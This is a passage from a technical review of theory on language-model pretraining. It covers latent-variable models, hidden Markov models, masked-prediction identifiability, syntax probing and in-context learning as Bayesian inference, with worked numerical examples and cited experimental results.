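Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Provable Advantage of Unsupervised Pretraining*, consider any latent-variable model that can be fitted by maximum likelihood. Next-token training is a form of maximum likelihood, since minimising the cross-entropy maximises the probability of the training text. Ge, Tang and colleagues object that the bounds of Saunshi and colleagues and of Wei and colleagues do not show that pre-training takes fewer labels than learning from labels alone.

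Their procedure has two steps. It first picks, from a family of latent-variable models, the one that gives m unlabelled examples the highest probability. It then keeps that model fixed and fits a predictor to n labelled examples, assuming that the label depends on the data only through the hidden variable z. The excess error is at most about

κ√(C_model/m) + √(C_predictor/n)

Each C measures how rich a family of functions is. Learning from the labels alone gives about √(C_both/n), where C_both covers the model and the predictor together. Pre-training therefore helps when unlabelled data are plentiful and the predictor is much simpler than the model.

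The constant κ comes from what they call the informative condition. In its basic form, it requires that

distance between joint distributions of x and z ≤ κ × distance between distributions of x

for every model in the family compared with the true one. In other words, a model that fits the visible data must also be roughly right about the hidden variable. The condition ignores differences that the predictor can undo. For instance, a model may swap the names "good" and "bad", because the labelled examples will reveal which is which.

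The mixed verdict violates the condition if each review is one word long. A model in which all reviews are mixed gives the words the same probabilities, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), as a model in which half are good and half are bad. The distance on the right is therefore zero while the distance on the left is 1, so no finite κ works. Ge and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which x is standard Gaussian noise and z = Ax for an unknown matrix A. The distribution of x is the same for every A, so even infinitely many unlabelled examples provide no information about z.

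In one of their favourable cases, r hidden factors drive d measurements, and a label depends linearly on the factors. With m unlabelled examples and n labelled ones, a refined analysis gives an error of about d/m + r/n, compared with d/n for ordinary regression. For 100 measurements, 5 factors, a million unlabelled examples and a thousand labelled ones, the errors are 0.0051 and 0.1. These figures leave out constants that grow when the factors affect the data only weakly. The other two cases are well-separated Gaussian clusters and contrastive learning.

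None of the three is a language model, so someone would still have to prove that the informative condition holds for text. Ge and colleagues calculate the posterior average of z from the fitted model and compare it to the features of a deep network. But a transformer that only predicts words has no explicit z, and a high likelihood does not guarantee that its features contain that average.

### What the features have to contain

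Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) argue in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* that the features of a perfect predictor must be a predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the earlier text that predicts the next token as well as the full text does. This is because a model's prediction depends on the earlier text only through its features. If the tokens are independent given a hidden variable, the posterior of that variable given the earlier text is such a summary. In a hidden Markov model, where the hidden state changes from token to token, the posterior of the next state is also a sufficient summary.

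However, a summary can predict the next word perfectly without containing the posterior. Zhang and colleagues state that when the order of the tokens doesn't affect their probability, a perfect next-token predictor's features must be sufficient for the hidden variable. The mixed verdict provides a counterexample if the three verdicts are equally common and the words of a review are independent given the verdict. After ten occurrences of "delicious" and ten of "bland", "mixed" is (0.04/0.03)¹⁰, or about 18, times as probable as "good". After twenty occurrences of "The", all three verdicts are equally probable. The next-word prediction is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) in both cases, so a summary that only has to predict the next word can be the same for both. The proof relies on an equivalence that holds for summaries that predict all future words.

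Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with 128 features on artificial sequences and tested whether probes could recover the posterior. Some sequences came from hidden Markov chains with four states and 64 tokens. The next state that a probe rated most probable matched the exact calculation 90.8% of the time. One token later, when the model no longer needed that posterior, a probe recovered it only 66.6% of the time, though results varied widely between runs. This suggests that the features mainly keep what helps with the next prediction. Probes for several other quantities also did worse, but some of those quantities depended on tokens the model had not yet received, so the poor results for them mean little.

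In another experiment, each sequence consisted of random points from one of 784 overlapping rectangles. A probe identified the correct rectangle in 99.5% of cases after 50 points and in 87.3% after 20. With rectangles of unequal widths, these figures fell to 88.5% and 66%.

On sequences of Gaussian numbers, a probe on the transformers' features at the tenth number recovered the mean and standard deviation of the first ten. It also recovered the tenth number but could only roughly estimate the other nine, so the transformers had not simply stored the sequence.

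These probes end in a softmax, so they estimate the logarithm of the posterior from the features, whereas the recovery identity gives the posterior itself as a linear function of probabilities. When tokens are independent, each one adds its own term to the log-posterior. The probes' success is therefore evidence about how transformers accumulate information across tokens, which the identity doesn't describe.

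### Words that depend on their neighbours

In real sentences, the next word depends on the preceding words even when the topic is known. In the proverb "The early bird catches the worm", a reader who knows that the topic is birds still needs the word "bird" to expect "catches" and not "catch". Similarly, if "the" made up 5% of the words on some topic and words were independent given the topic, one in every 400 pairs of neighbouring words would be "the the", which practically never occurs in English. Lee and colleagues themselves call exact independence a strong assumption that rarely holds in practice.

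Suppose that, in the restaurant reviews, opinion words occur only after "was" and "The" occurs only at the start of a sentence. After "was", good reviews continue with "delicious" 75% of the time and "bland" 25% of the time, and these percentages are reversed in bad reviews. If 40% of positions follow "was", the average word probabilities match the original table. But at q = 0.9, the true prediction after "was" is (0.7, 0.3, 0). The three formulas for q, which always agreed when the premise held, now give 3, 0 and 1.5. At the start of a sentence, the prediction is (0, 0, 1) for both good and bad reviews, so no formula can recover q from it.

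Lee and colleagues have a version of their theorem for approximate independence. It allows an additional hidden variable with m values, and some dependence may remain even when this variable and the label are both known. The excess error is then at most about

σ²d/n + ε_CI²/β² + ε_pre²/β²

Here d is the number of entries in U, which is the vocabulary size if U is the next word. Keeping only the km most important directions of ψ replaces d with km. ε_CI² is the average squared distance between the true prediction and the prediction that the hidden variables explain, and ε_pre² is the error in learning ψ. β is large when U depends strongly on the hidden variables. More labels reduce only the first term. Lee and colleagues suggest that removing the other two may require fine-tuning.

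Suppose that q is 0.9 or 0.1 equally often in the reviews with "was", and that the verdict is the only hidden variable. Then ε_CI² is 0.38 and 1/β² is 25, so the second term is about 9.5. The bound is uninformative here, because even a probe that ignores the text has a squared error of 0.32. The best linear probe has an error of 0.19, because it is exact after "was" and, elsewhere, no better than the probe that ignores the text.

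Treating position in the sentence as a second hidden variable restores independence, but good and bad reviews then have identical columns for the start of a sentence, so non-degeneracy fails. A prompt solves both problems. If every review ends with "The soup was", only one kind of position remains, and q = (p*(delicious) − 0.25)/0.5 holds exactly. This may be another reason prompts helped in the GPT-2 experiments of Saunshi and colleagues.

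Predicting more distant words also weakens the dependence. Lee and colleagues analyse a model that predicts the word counts in the second half of a document from the first half. Grammar links few words across the boundary, so it is more plausible that the halves are independent given the topics. If they are exactly independent, the number of labels needed grows only with the number of topics. Next-token prediction is the least favourable case because its target is right next to the context.

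In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) defend the recovery identity's premise for topics. They argue that word order matters in a sentence but hardly affects what a document is about. By de Finetti's theorem, if order didn't matter at all in a sequence of any length, the words would behave as if they were independent given some hidden variable, and the premise would hold. The researchers therefore expect language models to learn topics, even though the theorem does not strictly apply to text.

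To test this, they fitted latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard topic model that ignores word order, to Wikipedia articles and to newsgroup posts. They then trained probes to predict each document's proportions of the 20 LDA topics from language models' features. The table shows how often the probe and LDA agreed on a document's main topic.

| Model | Wikipedia | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
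| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 86.7% | 61.4% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 87.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT (110 million) | 84.9% | 56.3% |
| GPT-2 without training | 58.1% | 27.3% |

Training makes topics easier to predict from the features. But a probe on the untrained network already reaches 58.1% accuracy on Wikipedia, where guessing uniformly would give 5%, so much of the topic can be predicted from individual words without any learned inference. In a separate test on artificial documents with five topics, a probe trained together with its own word vectors reached 85.8%, compared with 82.8% for a probe on a trained transformer.

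Using LDA topics as the probe targets also favours the defence. LDA treats words as independent given the topics, so the probes test whether language models contain what such a model would extract from a document, but not whether the premise is true. They also provide little evidence about tasks where word order matters, such as telling "not bland, delicious" from "not delicious, bland".

The most direct evidence for a link with prediction is that, within the newsgroup posts, probes were more accurate at positions where the language model predicted words better. This remained true after controlling for the position itself and for how predictable the whole post was.

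## Text as a hidden Markov model

When the hidden variable is a fixed verdict or topic, neighbouring words still depend on each other, and the recovery identity fails. A hidden Markov model avoids this by letting the hidden variable change at every word. The model has a hidden state H₀ before the text begins and then one state per word (H₁, H₂ and so on). A transition matrix A gives the probability of each next state given the current one, and the emission matrix W gives the probability of each word given the state at its position. The state can then include grammar, so that after a singular noun, for example, the chain can move to a state that produces "catches" and never "catch".

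Given the state at a position, the word there is independent of the rest of the text, so the recovery identity holds at every position. Wei and colleagues use this to prove guarantees for masked-token prediction.

### From a masked word to the first hidden state

The task is to classify a text by the posterior of H₀. Each state has a weight, and the label is positive if the weighted sum of the posterior probabilities, μ·P(H₀ | text), is at least zero. (Any other threshold can be reduced to zero by subtracting it from every weight, because the probabilities add up to 1.) The label depends on the text, not on the actual value of H₀, so a classifier can use the posterior to label every text correctly.

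Suppose that the model's masked-token probabilities are exact, that every state has positive probability at every position, and that the columns of W are linearly independent. Then some linear probe on a single prediction labels every text correctly. To construct it, put a masked token in front of the text and let p be the model's prediction for that token. The state at the masked position is H₁, and the text now follows it, so

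p = W P(H₁ | text)

The left inverse of W turns p into the posterior of H₁. The task asks about H₀, but in the original text H₀ stood in the same place, just before the first word. Each state makes the text equally probable in both cases, so by Bayes' rule the two posteriors differ only through the starting probabilities:

P(H₁ = h | text) = r × [P(H₁ = h)/P(H₀ = h)] × P(H₀ = h | text)

Here r is a positive number that is the same for every state. Dividing each entry by the ratio in brackets gives r times the required posterior, and r doesn't change the sign of the score. Every step apart from r is linear, so one vector of word weights is enough to compute that sign.

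For a next-word predictor, which can't fill a gap before the first word, the same identity gives the posterior of the hidden state that produces the next word. This posterior helps with tasks about the end of a text.

### More states than words

W has one row per word and one column per state, so its columns can't be linearly independent if there are more states than words. Wei and colleagues expect that states will usually outnumber words, since hidden Markov models of language improve as they gain states.

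The condition is restrictive because it allows no more hidden states than tokens. In a hidden Markov model, the past affects the future only through the current state, so k states can carry at most ln k nats of information forward. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the limit is 11.8 nats, but a random ten-digit phone number contains 23. A non-degenerate hidden Markov model with this vocabulary therefore can't describe texts in which someone gives a phone number and later repeats it exactly.

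Prompt tuning can help because many tasks don't need the whole posterior. Let the hidden state be a restaurant reviewer's current opinion: good, bad or mixed. The word probabilities for "delicious", "bland" and "The" are (0.3, 0.1, 0.6), (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), as before. The task is to decide whether "good" is more than 1.5 times as probable as "bad". Suppose two texts lead to these posteriors:

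| | Good | Bad | Mixed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.43 | yes |
| Text 2 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | no |

The model predicts (0.213, 0.187, 0.6) for both, so no probe on that prediction can answer correctly.

Wei and colleagues treat a trained prompt vector as a fake word whose probability in each state we can choose freely. Suppose that after each word the opinion stays the same half the time, and otherwise moves from good to bad, from bad to mixed or from mixed to good. If the word right before the masked token is a fake word that occurs only in the good state, the state at the masked token can only be good or bad. The probability of "good" becomes 0.35/0.57 = 0.614 for the first text and 0.42/0.71 = 0.592 for the second. The model then predicts "delicious" with probabilities 0.223 and 0.218, so a cut-off of 0.22 separates the two texts.

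In general, the states that remain after the prompt must have linearly independent columns and must include every state with a nonzero weight in the task. They must also be exactly the states that the chain can reach in one step from some set of starting states. If every state can follow every other, the prompt excludes no states and so does not strengthen the theorem.

The proof also assumes that a trained network treats any prompt vector as it would treat a real word with those probabilities, although no such vectors appeared in pre-training. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, provide some evidence against this. They pre-trained small networks on sequences of coin flips, with a new random bias for each sequence, then tried to adapt them with prompts. Six trained vectors were enough to make a network predict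 a coin of bias 0.2 optimally, which the best six real tokens could not do. But no prompt adapted the networks optimally to an equal mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, although changing the weights could. A fake word that could occur only with those two biases would have solved the problem, so trained prompts seem less flexible than the theorem assumes. However, they made even untrained networks predict well, so a prompt evidently does more than select among hidden states that the network has learned.

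### Adding a permanent memory

Much of what people want to know about a text, such as its sentiment, stays the same from beginning to end. Wei and colleagues represent such facts with memory cells that never change. In their example, "The cow in the pasture rolled on the grass happily," one cell stores the subject (cow), another the location (pasture) and a third the sentiment (happily). The hidden state now consists of the cell in use and the word's grammatical role. "Cow" and "rolled" draw on the subject cell, while "pasture" and "grass" draw on the location cell. The task is a linear function of the posterior of one cell, such as the sentiment cell.

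Non-degeneracy could not realistically hold if we treated the memory and the hidden state together as one big state. English speakers use "the" for both cows and horses, so all the states that produce articles would have nearly the same column. The theorem for memory models requires only that some grammatical roles be informative about the relevant cell. For those roles, the columns for different cell contents must be linearly independent, and no weighted sum of them (other than zero) may equal a weighted sum of the columns for the remaining states.

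The probe has to find the informative positions, so Wei and colleagues replace the linear probe with an attention head. The head computes a score for each position from the model's prediction there and uses only the positions with the highest score. With suitable weights, this score is the probability that the position has an informative role. At the chosen positions, the head recovers the posterior of the cell from the predicted probabilities. It then adds the evidence from the word that occurs there, because the masked prediction does not use that word.

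This solves the version of the restaurant reviews in which opinion words occur only after "was" and "The" occurs only at the start of a sentence. The verdict is the memory, and the position in the sentence is the hidden state. The head selects positions where "The" has probability zero. At those positions, the formula used with the prompt "The soup was" recovers the posterior. If the posterior probability of "good" is 90% and the word that occurs is "delicious", which is three times as probable in good reviews as in bad ones, the odds rise from 9:1 to 27:1.

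The guarantee covers only texts with at least one position where the surrounding words make it certain that the role is informative. Wei and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a full sentence usually makes grammatical roles nearly certain, but the theorem requires a probability of exactly 1.

A prompt weakens the conditions further. Since the memory never changes, a fake word at the start can rule out irrelevant cell contents for the whole text. Then only the contents with nonzero weight in the task need independent columns, and it no longer matters which states the chain can reach in one step. Memory also makes the phone number possible, because ten cells can hold its ten digits.

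### Simulations and idealisations

Wei and colleagues tested the theory with a six-layer version of BERT, trained on artificial languages with 10 symbols and between 4 and 30 hidden states. Each training set had 5,000 sequences of 10,240 symbols, with 5% of the symbols masked. The labels came from the exact posterior of the first state, and there were 5,000 labelled sequences for training the probes. A linear probe received the model's ten predicted probabilities for a masked first symbol. Adding a trained prompt of 20 vectors improved accuracy for every number of states, especially when there were more states than symbols.

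The memory models had four hidden states and two to seven memory contents. Attention heads reached nearly 100% accuracy in every case, well above the accuracy of linear probes on ordinary hidden Markov models.

Both results agree with the theorems but have other possible explanations. The prompt adds about 15,000 trainable numbers to a probe that has only ten inputs, so it might help just by adding capacity. The memory task is also easier, because every symbol in the sequence can provide evidence about a memory that never changes, whereas evidence about the first state comes mostly from the symbols near it.

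The theorems do not cover approximate predictions. A tiny error in p can change the label of a text whose score is close to zero, especially if W is nearly degenerate. The proofs show that the right weights exist, but not how many labelled texts it takes to find them. The analysis also leaves out fine-tuning.

### Which masks determine the parameters

Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Masked prediction tasks*, ask whether perfect predictions determine the matrices A and W, apart from the names of the states. They assume that all states are equally common and that both matrices have linearly independent columns. Even under these assumptions, perfectly predicting one word from one other word does not determine A and W.

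Two languages can have very different hidden structures but the same probabilities for pairs of words. Suppose each language has three words and three hidden states, and at each step the state stays the same with probability 0.8 or moves to each of the others with probability 0.1. In the first language, each state produces one word two-thirds of the time and the other two one-sixth of the time each, with a different word most likely in each state. In the second, each state produces two of the words equally often and never the third, with a different pair for each state. In both languages, a word repeats immediately with probability 0.45, and each of the other words follows it with probability 0.275. The probabilities for pairs of words farther apart are also the same in both.

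The example follows the construction in Liu and colleagues' proof. When every row of W has the same sum, the best prediction of one word from its neighbour depends only on the product WAWᵀ. For a rotation R, replacing W with WR and A with RᵀAR leaves this product unchanged, because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. The new matrices describe a valid language as long as all their entries are still probabilities.

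The two languages differ in their statistics for three consecutive words. Given the middle word, the same word stands on both sides of it with probability 0.230 in the first language and 0.203 in the second. Liu and colleagues prove that predicting two of three neighbouring words jointly from the third always determines A and W. Their proof uses Kruskal's theorem, by which a three-way table has only one decomposition into a sum of products of vectors if the vectors are sufficiently independent, whereas a matrix usually has many.

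The theorem needs the joint probability of words 2 and 3 given word 1. This is the probability of word 2 given word 1, times the probability of word 3 given words 1 and 2. An exact next-word predictor supplies both factors. BERT predicts masked words separately, so it does not predict the pair directly, but a masked model also supplies both factors if training sometimes hides both words and sometimes only the third.

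The result depends on the kind of data. If each state produces a Gaussian-distributed vector instead of a word, and the means all have length 1, predicting one vector from another is enough to determine the parameters. The result also holds only for perfect predictions.

Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, study nearly perfect predictions. Suppose half of a corpus is code and half is prose, but a model treats code as three times as common as prose. Its odds in favour of code are too high by a factor of 3 in every context. If the visible words make the correct odds a million to one, the model's odds are three million to one, which barely affects any prediction. Cai and Shi prove that, when visible contexts identify the type of text this clearly, the excess loss from such an error shrinks exponentially with the number of visible words.

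In one of their simulations, the mask always left 31 of 63 tokens visible. They estimated that gradient descent would need about a billion steps to halve the error in the proportions. When a tenth of the masks left only one token visible, halving the error took 776 steps.

This error does little harm to a probe on long texts, because it barely changes the posteriors there either. It matters more on short texts, although a probe on the log-odds could correct it with a constant of ln 3. Next-word training also helps prevent the error, because each text begins with predictions from very little context.

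### Masked prediction and syntax

In a hidden Markov model, words depend on each other only through the chain of states. The model in Zhang and Hashimoto's *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* instead has a latent variable that affects every word, such as the topic, and direct links between some words, such as a verb and its object.

Their motivation was the finding, mentioned earlier, that masks unrelated to the label also help. They had continued BERT's pre-training on texts from three tasks (film-review sentiment, news topics and extreme political bias in news) and then fine-tuned it on few labels, only 20 for the first two tasks. Masking words from a task-specific list worked best, but masking only words outside the list also improved on the original BERT. Ordinary random masking helped too, with results closer to those from masking outside the list.

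Zhang and Hashimoto propose that the unrelated masks teach the model the direct links between words. They measure the link between two words by their conditional mutual information, which is how much one word helps predict the other when all the remaining words are known. If the remaining words already reveal the topic, two words related only by topic have almost no conditional mutual information. The topic can add at most twice its entropy given the remaining words. A masked model with a small excess loss estimates conditional mutual information accurately.

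To test whether these links correspond to grammar, they used BERT to estimate the measure for every pair of words in each sentence, then joined the words into the tree with the strongest links. They compared the trees with linguists' annotations for 389 sentences of at most ten words from *The Wall Street Journal*. The table shows the percentage of links that were correct, ignoring their direction and type.

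| Method | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Random tree | 28.5% |
| Ordinary PMI | 33.9% |
| Joining each word to the next | 54.1% |
| Klein and Manning's unsupervised parser (2004) | 55.9% |
| Conditional mutual information from BERT | 58.7% |

The improvement over joining neighbouring words is small overall, but much larger for some relations between words that are further apart. On a bigger sample, BERT's trees correctly linked 59% of direct objects to their verbs, compared with 30% for joining neighbours. They did worse than joining neighbours on numbers, which are usually next to the noun they modify.

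BERT's predictions thus contain syntactic information that nobody labelled. The experiment does not show that this information caused the gains in classification, since Zhang and Hashimoto measured the two separately.

### From chains to trees

Hidden Markov models improve considerably on fixed topics, but a chain of states represents nested clauses poorly. In "The cow that the dogs chase rolls", the writer has to remember the singular subject "cow" while completing a clause with the plural subject "dogs". Each additional level of nesting doubles the number of singular and plural combinations that the states must distinguish, so no finite number of states can handle every depth. A permanent memory doesn't solve this, because the writer has to store and discard subjects as clauses begin and end.

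Context-free grammars represent nesting with a tree. Their rules replace each hidden symbol with a string of symbols or words until only words remain. For example, a rule can replace the symbol for a sentence with those for a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A probabilistic grammar also assigns a probability to each rule. The inside algorithm uses these to calculate the probability that each hidden symbol produces each stretch of text, starting with single words and combining them into longer stretches. The probabilities for the whole sentence give the posterior of the symbol at the root.

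*Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies whether networks can learn such trees. Its artificial grammars have random rules that replace a symbol with two or three others, so the network must also learn which words belong together. No two symbols can directly produce the same pair or triple, but a stretch of text can still have several parses. Likewise, in English, "the complex houses" can be a noun phrase or a subject with its verb.

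Parley and colleagues predicted that the number of examples needed to identify the root grows only as a power of the vocabulary size and the number of rules. Convolutional networks and transformers matched the prediction. But these networks were trained on sentences with labelled roots, so the experiments don't explain why predicting words would reveal the root. Parley and colleagues also review earlier studies of next-token prediction, but those studies cover only trees of a fixed shape. On such trees, belief propagation computes the exact posteriors of the root and any masked words, and *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) uses it as the standard for judging transformers.

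Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025), in *Unraveling Syntax*, proved that the language-modelling loss on a context-free grammar breaks down into losses on its subgrammars. They also found that training on a subgrammar first consistently produced features that better reflected the grammar's structure, though it improved final performance only for tiny models.

Wu and Cai (2026), in *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, drop the assumption of exact probabilities and prove a guarantee for finite data. Their hidden states form trees, of which a chain is the simplest case, and the text may come from a mixture of several such models. They analyse a transformer that predicts masked tokens and fits its training data as well as possible. The number of training sequences it needs is polynomial in the sequence length, the vocabulary size, the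 number of hidden states and the number of models in the mixture. A bound based on the number of possible sequences would grow exponentially with length. The theorem's guarantee concerns the text that the model generates. It does not cover probes or show that gradient descent finds the best fit.

The linear-probe guarantee does not carry over easily to grammars. If each word comes from a category such as noun or verb, the recovery identity gives the posterior over a masked word's category. But the root, several levels up the tree, influences the masked word only through that category, so two sentences with different roots can lead to the same prediction.

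## Hidden sources behind whole documents

A grammar's tree covers one sentence, but some dependencies span a whole document. In a story set in a bar, a character is unlikely to order a "three course menu", even if the word "bar" last appeared many pages ago. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes two ways to model this. A model can let distant words affect the next word directly, or it can include a latent context for each document that changes all the document's next-word probabilities. This context could be the document's topic, its author or the task it carries out.

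The second assumption limits how much a predictor can lose by not knowing the source. Suppose a corpus mixes N equally common sources, one of which produced a given text. The true probability of the text is the average of its probabilities under all N sources, so it is at least 1/N times its probability under the actual source. The ideal predictor's total loss on the text is therefore at most ln N higher than if it had known the source. With a million sources, the difference is at most 13.8 nats for the whole text, or 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) lists a bound of the same form, ln N divided by the context length, for mixtures of transformers. If the sources make clearly different predictions, a predictor can stay within this limit only by inferring the source early and using that inference for the rest of the text.

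### Examples as evidence about a task

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", OpenAI's GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain this as the model inferring a hidden source.

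In their model, each document has a hidden concept θ that selects the transition matrix of a hidden Markov model. Biographies, for example, usually move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A model that predicts such documents perfectly averages over the concepts:

p*(answer | prompt) = Σ_θ p(answer | prompt, θ) p(θ | prompt)

Each example in the prompt is evidence about θ. If the posterior p(θ | prompt) concentrates on the right concept as the examples accumulate, the average reduces to the prediction under that concept. On this account, the model uses the prompt to select one of the sources that pre-training covered, rather than to learn something new.

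However, prompts don't look like documents. In a biography, "German" usually precedes an occupation and almost never "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the right concept. This does no harm if the prompt is equally improbable under every other concept, but it can mislead the model if a wrong concept makes the jumps between examples more probable.

Suppose the prompt could come from biographies or from cast lists, which give people's occupations. Each example is ten times as probable in a biography, but the jump to a new line with a new name is five times as probable in a cast list. Together, an example and a jump double the odds in favour of biographies, so ten of each multiply the odds by 1,024. If the jump were twenty times as probable in a cast list, each pair would halve the odds, and more examples would raise the probability the model gives to the wrong source.

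Xie and colleagues call the right concept distinguishable if, for every wrong concept θ,

KL(example in the prompt ‖ example under θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side is the average evidence against θ from the tokens of one example. The right side bounds the effect of the mismatch. ε_delim accounts for the delimiter, such as a line break, and is zero if delimiters are equally probable in all concepts and hidden states. ε_start is ln(1/c), where c is a lower bound on the probability that the right concept starts in any particular hidden state. With 100 hidden states, c cannot exceed 1/100, so ε_start is at least 4.6 nats. One example must then favour the right concept by a factor whose geometric mean exceeds 100, which is a demanding requirement for an example as short as "Albert Einstein was German".

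If the condition holds, the most probable answer under p* converges to the most probable answer under the right concept as the number of examples grows. The proof shows that the likelihood of every wrong concept, relative to that of the right one, shrinks exponentially. It also assumes that the right concept belongs to the pre-training mixture and that, under this concept, every hidden state can follow every other. Taken literally, the last assumption excludes a grammar that forbids some sequences.

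Some wrong concepts may be too similar to the right one to satisfy the condition, but they tend to give similar answers. Xie and colleagues prove, under further assumptions, that the remaining excess error falls roughly as 1/k, where k is the length of each example. Longer inputs therefore help by themselves, because inputs also contain evidence about the source.

### Simulations with five sources

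To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens from a mixture of five hidden Markov models. They trained small transformers and LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time) and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. The table shows results for 64 examples of ten tokens each.

| Model | Loss, 50-word vocabulary | Accuracy | Loss, 150-word vocabulary | Accuracy |
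|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 1.45 | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 1.28 | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 1.28 | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 1.31 | 99.2% |

The LSTM did best, perhaps because its structure resembles a hidden Markov model, although its loss was slightly higher than that of the larger transformers. Xie and colleagues also emphasise the improvement from 12 to 16 layers at equal loss, but the uncertainty intervals overlap for the smaller vocabulary, and the 16-layer model did worse than the 12-layer one for the larger vocabulary.

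The most informative experiments changed the training data. Extra examples in the prompt did not help when all the training documents came from a single concept, or when the training text had random transitions, even though that text contained every possible pair of neighbouring tokens. Prompts from five concepts absent from the training mixture also failed. We would expect these failures if the networks select among known sources. It is harder to tell whether large models have the same limitation, because nobody can easily check whether a task occurs in a web-sized corpus.

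Xie and colleagues also tested sets of four examples in all 24 orders, and accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders of the same set. In this mixture, an exact posterior can depend on the order because hidden states link neighbouring examples. The proof treats this dependence as a bounded error that enough evidence outweighs.

### Whether real models update as Bayesians

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test the account on data whose order is irrelevant, such as coin flips. After 50 flips, a Bayesian who knows that order doesn't matter gives heads the same probability on flip 51 as on flip 75. If the Bayesian samples flips 51 to 74 from the current predictions, the probability of heads on flip 75 stays the same on average, because the sampled flips contain no new information. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property.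 If a model lacks this property, adding its own samples to its input changes its predictions on average.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, all from 2023 or earlier. On coin flips with short continuations of 25 flips, most of the models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, with GPT-4 the main exception. Deviations were more frequent with continuations of 100 flips. On numbers from a Gaussian distribution, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also clearly deviated on invented patient records that paired a symptom with a disease. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than it should have as the number of observed flips grew. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

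The longer continuations are the weaker part of this evidence because, as Falck and colleagues note, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step does so at least once in 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations. The deviations on short Gaussian sequences and patient records are harder to explain by accumulated errors.

The test also rules out less than its conclusion suggests, because a perfect Bayesian can fail it by considering hypotheses in which order matters. Suppose a string of zeros and ones either alternates strictly or comes from a fair coin. If the string so far ends in 0 and makes alternation 80% probable, the correct probability of a 1 is 0.9 at the next position and 0.1 at the one after. Fifty real coin flips would exclude strict alternation, but not a slight tendency to alternate. The hidden Markov mixtures of Xie and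 colleagues also make order-dependent predictions, so their account never implied the martingale property for every prompt. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) raises the more general question of whether a next-token predictor trained without any latent variable can still correspond to one. By de Finetti's theorem, it does if its predictions ignore order, but trained models do not meet that condition.

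Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction when the order of the data is irrelevant, and ask how much these effects increase a model's loss. They split the model's average excess loss over the Bayesian prediction into the excess loss of its prediction averaged over all orders and the extra loss from using a single order, which is never negative. A model whose predictions depend heavily on the order therefore cannot have a low average excess loss.

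They measured the total for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, after mixing 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions. After 256 coin flips, the excess was 0.020 bits per prediction for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four symbols instead of two, the figures were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These losses are small, but by the paper's inequality, even an excess of 0.011 bits allows the probability of heads to differ by about 0.12 (root mean square) between two random orders. The 7-billion-parameter model did worse on a regression task where it had to predict a digit of the next number, with an excess of 0.388 bits after 25 pairs of numbers and 0.131 after 100.

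After 256 coin flips, the Bayesian prediction differs from the observed frequency of heads by less than half a percentage point, so low loss at that point doesn't show that a model is Bayesian. The two rules differ more after only a few symbols, when the observed frequencies give zero probability to any symbol that hasn't yet occurred. Chlon and colleagues report that in that range Qwen2.5 gives some probability to unseen symbols and is closer to the Bayesian rule. Adding one to each count has a similar effect because it is equivalent to Bayesian prediction with a uniform prior.

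Later work supports a limited version of the Bayesian account. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) concludes that trained models can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but that Xie and colleagues' theorem does not extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) checked whether models' probabilities were consistent with one another and matched a known posterior. They found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in the prompt. This matters to anyone who uses the probabilities themselves, for example to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial. A linear probe for a document's topic needs much less accurate probabilities, because a distorted posterior can still rank the correct topic first.

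### Features and the logarithm of the posterior

The account of in-context learning concerns predictions, whereas probes usually read the features f. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect f to the hidden source. In their model, c is a combination of discrete concepts, such as a topic and a sentiment, with any causal links among them. The context x and the next word y are independent given c. This is the premise of the recovery identity, so p* is again linear in the posterior:

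p*(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) p(c | x)

Softmax features are linear in the logarithms of probabilities, and the logarithm of this sum is not a linear function of anything simple. Liu and colleagues get around the sum with Bayes' rule, which gives, for every value of c,

ln p*(y | x) = ln p(c | x) + ln p(y | c) − ln p(c | x, y)

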